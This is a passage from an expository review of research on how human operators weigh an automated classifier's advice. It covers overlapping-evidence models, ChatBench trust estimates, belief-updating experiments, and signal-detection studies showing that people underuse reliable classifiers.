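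impairment if τ_classifier < τ_operator × (t + 2λ − 2)/t

automation if τ_classifier > τ_operator × [2t − 1 + √((2t − 1)² + 8tλ)]/(4tλ)

Impairment is possible only if the overlap exceeds 1 − t/2, where t is the operator's trust. Impairment is therefore impossible for an operator with a trust of 1 if at least half of the classifier's evidence is new to them.

Counting cues shows why a better classifier can make the team less accurate. Suppose the operator has 100 cues, enough to be right 76.0% of the time without the classifier, and already has about 90% of the classifier's cues. The table applies the model to increasingly capable classifiers, with trust set to 1.

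| Classifier's cues | Of these, shared | Classifier alone | Operator who assumes independence | Ideal operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 29 | 26 | 64.8% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 80 | 72 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 110 | 99 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 77.1% |

With the 29-cue classifier, the operator counts 26 of their own cues twice and the other 74 once. All the cues are equally informative, so they should have equal weight, and the uneven weighting lowers accuracy more than the classifier's three new cues raise it. A classifier that improved from useless to 64.8% accurate would therefore make this operator slightly less accurate. As the classifier improves further, the operator eventually counts nearly all their own cues twice, so the weights even out and accuracy recovers. At 110 cues, the classifier lacks only one of the operator's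 cues, and the operator gives the classifier's 11 new cues half the weight of the shared ones, so the classifier alone is more accurate than the operator using it.

At even prior odds, an operator with a trust of 1 never falls more than about 1.4 percentage points below the classifier in this model, even if the overlap is complete. Operators who trust the classifier too much can fall further below it.

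Undertrust can help because it limits the damage from double counting. If the operator in the table had a trust of 0.3, the 29-cue classifier would leave their accuracy at 76.0% instead of lowering it to 75.1%. With the 110-cue classifier, the same undertrust would reduce accuracy from 76.9% to 76.5%. Kong and colleagues prove that undertrust never helps when the classifier is at least as capable as the operator. They conclude that a designer should not aim for a trust of 1 in every case, and should withhold the outputs of a weak classifier that largely repeats what operators know.

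Assuming even prior odds is a serious limitation because most operators look for rare conditions, but Kong and colleagues show that relaxing this assumption strengthens their warning. Any classifier in the impairment or automation region at even odds stays there at every other prior, and these regions can only grow.

They also say that automation is inevitable as classifiers improve. This is true for operators who keep ignoring the overlap no matter how good the classifier gets, but not for ideal operators.

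### Estimates from ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from one language model, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. The analysis covers 315 workers who answered a question alone, stated how confident they were, then consulted the language model and answered again. It includes 2,199 pairs of answers, after excluding conversations in which the language model never gave a definite answer.

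Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with a model's help. Even so, their estimated trust was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), meaning they gave the model's evidence just over a quarter of the Bayes-rational weight. A second estimation method gave 0.254. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4%, which puts GPT-4o in the automation region. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

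The trust estimate is precise but hard to interpret. To measure the strength of a model's evidence on a question, Kong and colleagues counted how often the model answered it correctly in up to 50 attempts. In 62% of the observations, the model was right every time or wrong every time, which they treated as log-odds of about +5.3 or −5.3. A worker saw one conversation without this record, so they could hardly have given the evidence its full weight. Low estimated trust may therefore reflect this missing information as well as any reluctance to rely on the model.

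A simulation suggests that workers might have been more accurate had they relied more on GPT-4o. When a worker's first answer differed from the model's, a simple rule chose the one more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the model's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its errors, which the rule could not do.

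The data are much less informative about awareness of overlap. One estimation method put awareness at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest value the model allows. Estimates of the overlap itself also differ. The first method gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, while the second gives 0.07 and 0.13, which reverses the order. Kong and colleagues prefer the second because it compares the workers' and the models' accuracy directly, question by question. By that method, the overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

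At a trust of 0.285, impairment would require an overlap above 0.86, far higher than any of these estimates. ChatBench can therefore show the accuracy people lose by relying too little on a strong model, but it is a poor test of whether double counting makes them less accurate than they would be alone.

### Estimating a quantity instead of choosing a label

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions about a different task nine months earlier. The same six researchers wrote both papers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. In the earlier paper, the operator estimates a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, and the penalty is the squared error. Its model has no trust parameter, and the paper contains no data.

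Its central theorem splits the effect of a classifier into two parts:

benefit = value of the classifier's new information − penalty for misusing it

The value is the improvement that an ideal operator would get, so it is never negative. The penalty measures how far the actual operator's estimates are from the ideal operator's. For example, suppose that the prior knowledge and the operator's own evidence each have a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1. Without a classifier, the operator's average squared error is 0.50. The new information from a classifier with a precision of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.85 could lower this error by only 0.003, but an operator who ignores the overlap incurs a penalty of 0.038, so the error rises to about 0.535.

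As in the later model with a trust of 1, a weak classifier does harm once the overlap exceeds one half. The capability it needs before it starts to help is also nearly the same:

- for labels, at even prior odds: τ_operator × (2λ − 1)
- for estimates: (τ_prior + τ_operator) × (2λ − 1)

Here τ_prior is the precision of the operator's prior knowledge. The more the operator knows in advance, the better the classifier must be.

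The models differ more when the overlap is high. For labels at even prior odds, the operator and some classifiers are more accurate together than either is alone, as long as the overlap is incomplete. For estimates, no classifier allows this once the overlap reaches a lower threshold, which is 0.75 when the prior and the operator's evidence are equally precise. Above that threshold, as the classifier improves, the best choice switches directly from the operator alone to the classifier alone.

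The difference comes from the prior. An operator who counts evidence twice overweights the shared cues relative to the other cues, and the evidence as a whole relative to the prior. At even odds the prior favours neither label, so the second mistake cannot change a decision. When the prior is informative, as it is for any operator looking for something rare, either mistake can change a decision.

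Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field of work. If a classifier improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the operator already has stays about the same. That share would change if the classifier used new sensors or new kinds of records, or if operators shifted their attention to things the classifier cannot detect. The ChatBench estimates only partly support the argument, because overlap varied by subject but also differed between the two language models.

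## Laboratory experiments on reported beliefs

Psychologists and economists measure how far evidence changes people's beliefs by asking them for a probability, showing them the evidence and asking again. In most such experiments, the researchers state the base rate and the error rates, so they can compare people's answers with the correct probability. Operators often lack those figures, and a recent experiment with an AI classifier tested how people update without them.

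### When people know the base rate and the error rates

The best-known task is the mammogram problem. Participants read how common cancer is, how often a mammogram detects it and how often it gives a false alarm, and then judge the probability of cancer after a positive result. *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate* (Rottman, 2016) reports that even doctors answered very poorly in early studies, and that a common mistake was to give the hit rate as the answer. A screener who did this in the baggage example would say 90% instead of 27%.

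Base-rate neglect is usually partial. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues had a computer draw eight beads, one at a time, from either a mostly blue box or a mostly green one. Participants gave the probability of each box before the first bead and after every bead. They behaved as if they shrank their previous log-odds a little towards zero (even odds) with each new bead. As a result, the latest beads counted most, and a bead changed their log-odds more when it contradicted their current belief than when it supported it.

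Shrinkage of this kind also limits confidence. Ashinoff and colleagues simulated a person who multiplies their previous log-odds by 0.88 and the new evidence by 0.51, with boxes that hold the two colours in a ratio of 60 to 40. However many blue beads this person saw in a row, they would never become more than 85% sure that the box was the mostly blue one, because at 85% each bead adds only as much as the shrinkage removes. Ashinoff and colleagues also found some support for the idea that people hold their earlier beliefs in mind imprecisely, which would make it reasonable to discount those beliefs.

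People also tend to give new evidence too little weight, especially when it is strong, according to economist Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024) that when those experiments showed people a single piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio was never below 1.5.

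They therefore tested a wider range. Each of 500 online participants saw one card from either a green or a purple deck and judged which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that gave likelihood ratios from 1.02 to 20. The decks were equally likely at the start, so base-rate neglect could not affect the answers. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the move depended too little on the strength of the card. The average response fitted this curve, where strength is the size of the change in log-odds:

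perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

By this formula, a card worth 0.1 counts as about 0.15, so people overreact to it. A card as strong as the alarm in the baggage example, worth 2.89, counts as only 1.97. People switch from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but can only estimate its strength. Because people know their estimate is rough, they adjust it towards the strength they expect of typical evidence. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. In line with this explanation, the effect was larger among participants who had less practice at the task, did worse on a test of reflective thinking or said they were less sure of their answers.

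The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence. If operators respond the same way, they are likely to underrate a good classifier's alarms and overrate a risk score that is only slightly above average.

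### How someone can neglect both the base rate and the evidence

People underweight the base rate, which makes them change their minds too much, and also underweight strong evidence, which makes them change their minds too little. These findings are compatible because the base rate and the evidence have separate weights in the log-odds equation, and both weights can be below 1.

Rottman estimated how much weight 214 physicians gave to their prior beliefs and to test results. The physicians read about patients who might have colorectal cancer and estimated the probability of cancer before any test and after each possible result of four tests. They also stated how often they thought each test was right, so Rottman could compare their updated probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem implied from each physician's own beliefs. After a positive result, the estimated weights were 0.66 on the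 prior log-odds and 0.83 on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a screener applied these weights to the baggage example. The prior log-odds would shrink from −3.89 to −2.57, and the alarm would add 2.40 instead of 2.89. The total would be −0.17, or a probability of 46%, when the correct answer is 27%. The screener underweights the alarm but still overestimates the probability of a banned item, because they underweight the rarity of banned items even more. If half of all bags held a banned item, the prior log-odds would be zero, so shrinking them would change nothing, and the screener would say 92% when the correct answer was 95%. The same weights can therefore look like overreaction when the condition is rare and underreaction when it is common.

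About 64% of the physicians' answers after a positive result were too high given their own stated beliefs. Rottman nevertheless considers the results encouraging, because an earlier study that used the same method had found weights on the prior between 0.03 and 0.43. The physicians may also have updated better than their weights suggest, because random error in reported beliefs would produce regression weights below 1 even if people updated perfectly.

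How people react to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants underreacted to evidence when they judged the underlying state and overreacted when they used the same information to forecast an outcome. Operators mostly judge states, such as whether a bag holds a bomb. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute both errors to limits on attention and mental processing, and their model predicts overreaction in complex environments.

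### People against a computer in 1965

In the early 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards showed people poker chips drawn from one of two bags and found that they revised their beliefs too cautiously. He proposed that in military warning systems, experts should judge how probable each piece of intelligence was under each hypothesis, and a computer should combine these judgements using Bayes' theorem.

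*The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation* (Schum, Goldstein and Southard, 1965) reports an experiment run at Ohio State University for the US Air Force. Four trained students evaluated the troop movements of a fictional enemy. For each build-up of forces, they received reports on 25 attributes, such as the number of air support squadrons, and assigned probabilities totalling 100% to eight possible enemy plans. They also estimated how probable each attribute was under each plan. A computer applied a version of Bayes' theorem to each evaluator's own estimates, so it differed from that evaluator only in how it combined the evidence.

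The first experiment lasted 30 sessions of four hours. For roughly the first half, the computer gave the true plan a higher probability than the evaluators did, and after that their probabilities were about equal. Over the whole experiment, the plan the computer rated most probable was correct significantly more often than the evaluators' top choice. A questionnaire suggested that this was partly because two of the evaluators were still ignoring at least 8 of the 25 attributes after 28 sessions.

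In the second experiment, Schum and colleagues made some of the reconnaissance reports vaguer. They expected this to favour the computer, but the evaluators gave the true plan a higher average probability than the computer did. Both picked the true plan for around 56% of the build-ups, so the evaluators were more confident but no more accurate. Schum and colleagues point out that evaluators faced no penalty for being certain and wrong, and that writing 100% beside one plan was less work than dividing it among eight.

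The evaluators saw the computer's probabilities only in the following session, so the study does not show how its output would have changed their beliefs. It does show that reported probabilities depend on how the researchers score them. Many later experiments, including the one described next, use a payment rule under which participants do best by reporting their true beliefs.

### An AI classifier that gives only a label

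Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied people who receive a classifier's advice without knowing how it relates to the truth. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) They recruited 377 US residents online and showed each of them 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. A pop-up then showed the recommendation of an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer.

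The classifier was correct about 76% of the time, while the participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time.

The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the classifier. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time and more accurate than most people. The pop-up also gave this second group figures that the paper's text describes as the rates of correct recommendations for people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%). The paper's screenshot shows predictive values instead: 73% of the people labelled "Over 21" are over 21, as are 20% of those labelled "Under 21".

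After dropping 68 rounds in which time ran out, Kovach and colleagues had 60,252 pairs of beliefs. On average, participants moved 0.070, or 7 percentage points, towards the recommendation, but the size of the move depended heavily on where they started:

- **Advice that confirmed an extreme belief** had almost no effect. Participants who started at 90% or more and saw "Over 21" moved by less than one point on average.
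- **Advice that contradicted an extreme belief** had the largest effect. Participants who started at 10% or less and saw "Over 21" went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who started at 90% or more and saw "Under 21" went from 97.6% to 77.6%.
- **Advice that contradicted a moderate belief** had a smaller effect, about 8 points for participants who started within 10 points of even odds.

Kovach and colleagues also estimated the starting belief at which confirming advice stops having any effect on average. For "Over 21" advice, this was a 0.620 probability that the person was over 21, and for "Under 21" advice it was 0.310.

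Participants should have learned something from the classifier's agreement. The classifier said "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people over 21 and 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were independent of the participants' errors, agreement should have raised their belief that the person was over 21 from 62% to 82%. Some errors probably overlapped, since both judged the same photograph, but the correlation between the participants' answers and the recommendations was only 0.23. Ignoring the agreement would matter to an operator who needs to be 80% sure before acting, because 62% is below that threshold and 82% is above it.

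Participants' final answers were on the correct side of 50% for 66.2% of the photographs, up from 61.8%. If they had adopted every recommendation, they would have reached 76%.

The extra information made little difference. The two groups updated in almost the same way, and both left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time. The group with the information ended up putting the classifier's accuracy at 68%, and the group without it at 67%. Kovach and colleagues suggest that accuracy figures might matter more where people's beliefs about a classifier are further from the truth.

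The recommendation "Under 21" was right 80% of the time and "Over 21" 73%, but both groups of participants thought "Over 21" was more reliable. This misjudgment may be why "Under 21" shifted extreme beliefs less.

### How much individuals differed

The averages combine people who behaved very differently. Of the 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer, and another 302 changed some but fewer than half. Those 32 were no better at judging ages than the rest, so their skill did not justify ignoring the classifier.

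No participant reliably moved their beliefs away from the recommendations. Only 46.7% of participants had a clear individual threshold, for both recommendations, beyond which confirming advice had no effect. Participants gave the classifier more weight when they thought it was more accurate and less when they were more confident in their own first answers.

### Why a distorted Bayes' theorem does not fit

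The standard equation for imperfect updating puts a weight b on the classifier's evidence and a weight d on the person's own evidence. Kovach and colleagues fitted a version that also allows a constant lean towards one answer, and estimated a b of 0.51 and a d of 0.78, which is automation neglect. But the equation predicts the reverse of the observed pattern of changes in belief.

Without any distortion, "Over 21" adds 1.01 (the logarithm of 2.75) to a person's log-odds, whatever their starting belief. This raises a belief of 45% to 69%, but a belief of 2.5% only to 6.6%, because the same step covers fewer percentage points near the ends of the scale. A smaller b shortens the step for every starting belief. A d below 1 pulls extreme beliefs towards the middle, but with the fitted values someone at 2.5% still reaches only 10%.

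The participants' answers fit Bayesian updating poorly. To go from 2.5% to 31.8%, a Bayesian would need a likelihood ratio of about 18, as strong as the alarm in the baggage example. Going from 45% to 53% would take a ratio of about 1.4, even though participants saw the same three words in both cases.

Two other rules work with probabilities directly. Under the contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed in 2024, each recommendation stands for a particular belief, and the person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

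new belief = ε × old belief + (1 − ε) × target

For "Over 21", the fitted target was 85% and ε was 0.70, so people moved 30% of the way from their initial belief to the target. Someone who starts at 2.5% moves the most because they are furthest from the target. The weakness of the rule is that it also predicts that someone who starts at 97.5% will move towards 85%, becoming less sure when the classifier agrees with them.

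The inertial rule avoids this by treating the recommendation as a range. "More likely Over 21" means a probability of at least 50%. A person whose belief is already in that range has no reason to change it, and anyone else moves part of the way to its nearest edge:

new belief = w × old belief + (1 − w) × 50%

The fitted w was 0.44. In a more flexible version, the edge need not be at 50%, and the best fit was 68% for "Over 21" and 41% for "Under 21". The table uses the fitted values to calculate the change in percentage points after "Over 21" for three starting beliefs. The last row gives the average changes of participants who started near those beliefs.

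| | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem, assuming independence | +4 | +24 | +2 |
| Bayes' theorem with fitted weights | +7 | +17 | −0.4 |
| Contraction rule | +25 | +12 | −4 |
| Inertial rule, edge at 50% | +27 | +3 | 0 |
| Inertial rule, fitted edge | +27 | +9 | 0 |
| Participants | +29 | +8 | less than 1 either way |

Kovach and colleagues also calculated how much of the predictable variation in final beliefs each rule captured, counting a rule of never updating as zero. The distorted Bayes' theorem captured 42%, the contraction rule and the simple inertial rule 91% each, and the flexible inertial rule 95%. The simple inertial rule outperformed the distorted Bayes' theorem with one adjustable number instead of three, so flexibility alone does not explain the differences.

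Two of the three researchers helped to devise the inertial rule, but the team registered its plan to compare the rule with the Bayesian models before collecting data. They added the contraction rule and the tests of the three patterns later. The advantage is also less marked for individuals. Kovach and colleagues estimated that about a third of participants followed the distorted Bayes' theorem, assuming the rest followed the flexible inertial rule.

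The inertial and contraction rules still fitted better when Kovach and colleagues repeated the comparison on the assumption that people's true beliefs were less extreme than the ones they reported. This addresses the objection that people who drag a slider to 0% are not literally certain. If they were, then under Bayes' theorem, they could never change their minds.

A large change from an extreme belief may also be sensible. These participants were often very confident in a task where they were right only 62% of the time, and someone who realises this when a classifier disagrees should change their belief more than the formula implies. The Bayesian answer is also unclear when the error rates are unknown.

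### From reported beliefs to decisions

Guessing strangers' ages differs greatly from screening bags. Participants typically gave their first answer within four seconds, for a chance at a $6 bonus, and never learned whether they or the classifier had been right. Half of the people in the photographs were over 21, while most operators look for something rare. Leaving the slider alone was also the easiest response, although participants whose extreme beliefs the classifier confirmed still typically took two seconds to submit the same answer.

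A reported probability may also differ from the belief that a person would act on. Even if the two match, a large change in belief can leave the decision unchanged. For example, a bouncer who turns away anyone more likely than not to be under 21 would turn away a customer with a 31.8% chance of being 21 or older, and also one with a 2.5% chance.

Average beliefs can be misleading about decisions. A person who followed the simple inertial rule exactly would move towards 50% but never past it, so the classifier could never change which label they thought more likely. Yet the share of answers on the correct side of 50% rose by more than four points, so some participants must have crossed it. An average move of 8 points near even odds can come from many people who stay where they are and a few who switch sides.

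## Laboratory experiments that compare accuracy with the optimum

In many experiments, participants sort cases into two kinds, sometimes alone and sometimes with a classifier, without stating a probability. The researchers count hits and false alarms. They calculate each person's own d′ from the solo trials, and they know the classifier's d′ because they programmed it. They then use the formulas for an ideal operator to calculate the best d′ that the two could reach together, and compare it with the d′ the person actually reached with the classifier's help.

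### Sorting orange samples from blue ones

Bartlett and McCarley ran three such experiments at Flinders University in Australia, with 40, 37 and 36 participants. They asked participants to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into two strains. Each sample was a square of blue and orange pixels, with about 52% in one colour, and participants had to say which colour was more common. Each participant judged 100 samples alone and 100 with a classifier, which gave its label just before each sample appeared. Participants read in the instructions that the classifier was right 93% of the time, and after every answer they saw whether they had been correct.

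A computer drew the classifier's evidence at random from one of two normal distributions, depending on the true colour. The distributions' means were three standard deviations apart, so the classifier's d′ was 3. Because the classifier did not analyse the picture, its errors were independent of the participants' errors, and overlapping evidence cannot explain the results.

In the first experiment, the classifier's help raised the hit rate (the share of orange samples that participants called orange) from 82% to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 14% to 10%. At these rates, if the two colours were equally common, participants would be right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the classifier. The classifier alone was right 93% of the time. The other two experiments gave very similar figures. Across all three, the classifier raised participants' d′ by an average of 0.54, about a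 third of the possible gain, leaving it 1.00 below the ideal.

That ideal assumes that the operator sees how strong the classifier's evidence is. In the first and third experiments, participants saw this as a number beside the label, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second they saw only the colour, so the fairer standard is an ideal operator with two cutoffs, one for each label. Participants fell 0.65 short of that standard too. Seeing the number does not seem to have helped, since d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments that showed it and by 0.55 in the one that did not. In her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) also reports that performance was just as inefficient when the strength of the evidence was shown in other formats.

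### Simple strategies as yardsticks

A designer who knows that people will fall short of the ideal still needs to know by how much. Bartlett and McCarley therefore calculated how well participants would have done with several simpler strategies:

- Best decides: whichever of the two has the higher d′ makes every decision. Here that nearly always means copying the classifier's label without looking at the sample.
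- Coin flip: when the person and the classifier disagree, the person picks one of the two answers at random.
- Probability matching: when they disagree, the person goes with the classifier as often as the classifier is right, here 93% of the time. People do something similar in guessing games. If one option wins 70% of the time, many choose it on about 70% of turns, although they would win more by choosing it every time.

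The middle columns of the table show the formulas' results for a person with a d′ of 2, close to the participants' level, and no bias towards either colour. The last column gives Bartlett and McCarley's results for the three experiments combined.

| Strategy | Joint d′ | Correct answers | Participants' d′ compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of graded evidence | 3.61 | 96.4% | 1.00 lower |
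| Equal weighting of graded evidence | 3.54 | 96.1% | 0.92 lower |
| Two ideal cutoffs | 3.27 | 94.9% | 0.69 lower |
| Say "orange" if either does | 3.09 | 88.7% | 0.46 lower |
| Best decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.29 lower |
| Probability matching | 2.90 | 92.7% | 0.11 lower |
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% | 0.27 higher |

On average, participants would have done better to copy every label. This was clear in the first two experiments and slightly less certain in the third, where the 95% interval for the difference just reached zero.

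Equal weighting does almost as well as ideal weighting, so participants didn't need to work out precise weights. Bartlett and McCarley suggest an even easier rule of accepting the label when the number beside it is high and otherwise relying on one's own judgment.

The fourth row shows that a person can have a high d′ without giving a larger share of correct answers. Someone who says "orange" whenever either of the two does identifies 99% of the orange samples but misjudges 21% of the blue ones. Their d′ is above 3, yet they give no more correct answers than someone who flips a coin when the two disagree.

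### Why a matching score does not identify the strategy

Probability matching gave the d′ closest to the participants', but they were almost certainly not using it. A person with a d′ of 2 would disagree with this classifier on about 20% of samples. A probability matcher would follow their own judgment in only 7% of those cases, overruling the classifier on about 1.4% of all samples. This is equivalent to cutoffs of about −1.9 after "orange" and +1.9 after "blue". The participants' estimated cutoffs averaged −0.54 and +0.60, so they overruled the classifier much more often.

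The ideal cutoffs were −1.19 and +1.19. Participants moved theirs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, a pattern researchers call a sluggish cutoff. Bartlett and McCarley cite Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), who had also found that people adjusted their cutoffs less than the ideal model required. That experiment concerned combat identification, in which a device on a soldier's rifle queries a transponder on another soldier's helmet to help tell friend from foe.

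A different account fits the data from the mineral task about as well. Participants may have kept a single cutoff and deferred to the classifier in some fraction of disagreements, which varied from person to person. The two accounts were one point apart on a measure of fit where a difference of three points counts as considerable evidence. Bartlett and McCarley lean towards sluggish cutoffs because the deference account fits only if participants' rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, which they find unlikely. But in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, some people never changed an answer while others changed many, so wide differences between people are not that surprising.

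Under the sluggish-cutoff account, people overrule the classifier when the sample strongly suggests the other colour, whereas under the random-deference account they are just as likely to overrule it when they can barely tell the colour. This matters in practice because overruling a good classifier at random reduces accuracy, as in Lehner and colleagues' example.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tried to distinguish between the accounts by varying the task's difficulty. In two experiments, participants saw numerical readings and judged whether a signal was present. In the best-fitting model, people choose at random on each trial between shifting their cutoff and deferring outright to the classifier. If that is right, the same person may weigh the classifier's label against the reading on one trial and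 hardly look at the reading on the next.

### Better classifiers, less efficient use

A classifier that is right 93% of the time is a hard test of how well people use automation, because those who ignore it fall far short of the accuracy they could reach. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave participants classifiers that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% classifiers improved participants' discriminability, but the 60% classifier did not. Yet participants came close to ideal performance with the 60% classifier and fell furthest below it with the 96% classifier.

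A person can come close to ideal accuracy with a poor classifier without having judged its quality well, because even ideal use of its labels adds little to the person's own accuracy. For example, a person with a d′ of 2 is right 84.1% of the time alone. By the two-cutoff formulas, ideal use of a binary classifier would raise this to 84.6% if the classifier is right 60% of the time, 90.7% if it is right 85%, and 96.6% if it is right 96%. If this person ignored every label, they would be half a percentage point below the ideal in the first case and more than 12 points below it in the last.

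The newest replication, *Leaving money on the table*, also varied the difficulty of the task. Its 127 participants were less accurate than the ideal in every condition, and the shortfall was largest when the classifier was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should rely on the classifier more in both cases, but the participants did not increase their reliance enough and lost substantial accuracy as a result.

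Researchers outside this group found the same pattern with a different task. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors in a factory. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller. A red or green square showed the classifier's verdict. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one. The researchers varied how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped, so that half the students had a d′ of 1 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak classifier (d′ of 1) and a strong one (d′ of 2.3).

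Douer and Meyer tested the measure of responsibility described earlier, which is the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the classifier's output is known. Each cell of the table gives the ideal value and then the average they observed.

| Student's d′ | Classifier's d′ | Joint d′ | Distance between cutoffs | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.2 | 69% / 77% |
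| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 / 2.0 | 3.9 / 2.0 | 12% / 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 / 2.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 87% / 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 47% / 60% |

The responsibility measure predicted behaviour fairly well except when students who were weak at the task had a strong classifier. Those students should have followed the classifier's label almost every time, but they departed from it far more often. They reached a d′ of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the label every time. In this condition, a high responsibility score means that the students were adding errors.

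In a second experiment, 30 more students, all with a d′ of 1, used two strong classifiers. The first had a cutoff that suited the students' payoffs. The second had a cutoff so low that it flagged 65% of the good items along with nearly all the defective ones. The ideal responsibility rises from 12% with the first classifier to 73% with the second, because about half of the second classifier's red labels are wrong. Across the two experiments, predicted and measured responsibility were strongly correlated.

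The students also judged their own contribution fairly well. In the first experiment, their average ratings put the four combinations in the same order as the measured values, with weak students who had a strong classifier at the bottom. However, the instructions may have influenced how they worked. Douer and Meyer had told them that their mission was to compare two systems the factory was thinking of buying, which gave them a reason to check a classifier's labels rather than accept them. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, Saad and Meyer point out that earlier work had not considered how the presentation of a system's role affects its users, and they adapted the model to include this effect.

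### Searching bags and comparing faces

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three experiments with a task closer to a screener's job than judging coloured squares and rectangles, which requires no search or expertise. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without a classifier that was right 93% of the time. The experiments varied when the label appeared relative to the image, how sure participants could be of the target's appearance, and how common knives were. None of these factors made much difference. Performance was closest to the coin-flip prediction, the lowest of those tested, and well below what people had achieved with coloured squares.

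The classifier in these experiments showed its result only as text. Participants who read that there was a knife still had to look for it, and those who failed to find it may have concluded that the classifier was wrong. Professional screeners may find an alarm easier to check because their machines frame the suspicious area.

In another baggage experiment, Bartlett used a classifier that was right 95% of the time and varied whether its errors tended to be misses or false alarms. She found no evidence that false alarms harmed people's performance more than misses did, although some earlier studies had suggested this.

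Border guards and police officers match faces as part of their job. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments in which people saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, then judged whether two photographs showed the same person. People aided by the system consistently performed worse than the system alone. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that performance was closest to the least efficient strategies it considered.

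With real X-rays and faces, the classifier's errors may overlap with the operator's. In 2022, McCarley's group tested the effect of such overlap with a numerical task. The classifier's observations were correlated with some participants' own observations and independent of others'. The overlap did not change how efficiently people used the classifier. This may be partly because people underweighted the classifier, which limits the harm from counting shared evidence twice.

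### What might cause the shortfall

Accuracy data show how far people fall short of the optimum but not why. In the mineral task, the classifier was right 93% of the time and a participant's own d′ was about 2.2, so the ideal cutoffs were ±1.19. The participants' cutoffs were about 0.57 from the midpoint. Those cutoffs would be ideal for someone who thought the classifier was right only 78% of the time, or for someone who believed the 93% figure but thought their own d′ was 4.6, which is close to perfect. Distrust of the classifier and overconfidence in oneself therefore lead to the same decisions in this task.

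Douer and Meyer blame overconfidence, and their questionnaire gives some support. On a seven-point scale, students with a d′ of 1 rated their own ability to tell good items from defective ones at 4.5 on average, while students as a whole rated a classifier with the same d′ at only 3.9. Students with a d′ of 2.3 rated themselves at 5.3 and an equally good classifier at 5.4. Only the weaker students, then, seem to have overrated themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. Participants responded too little to an AI system's predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI.

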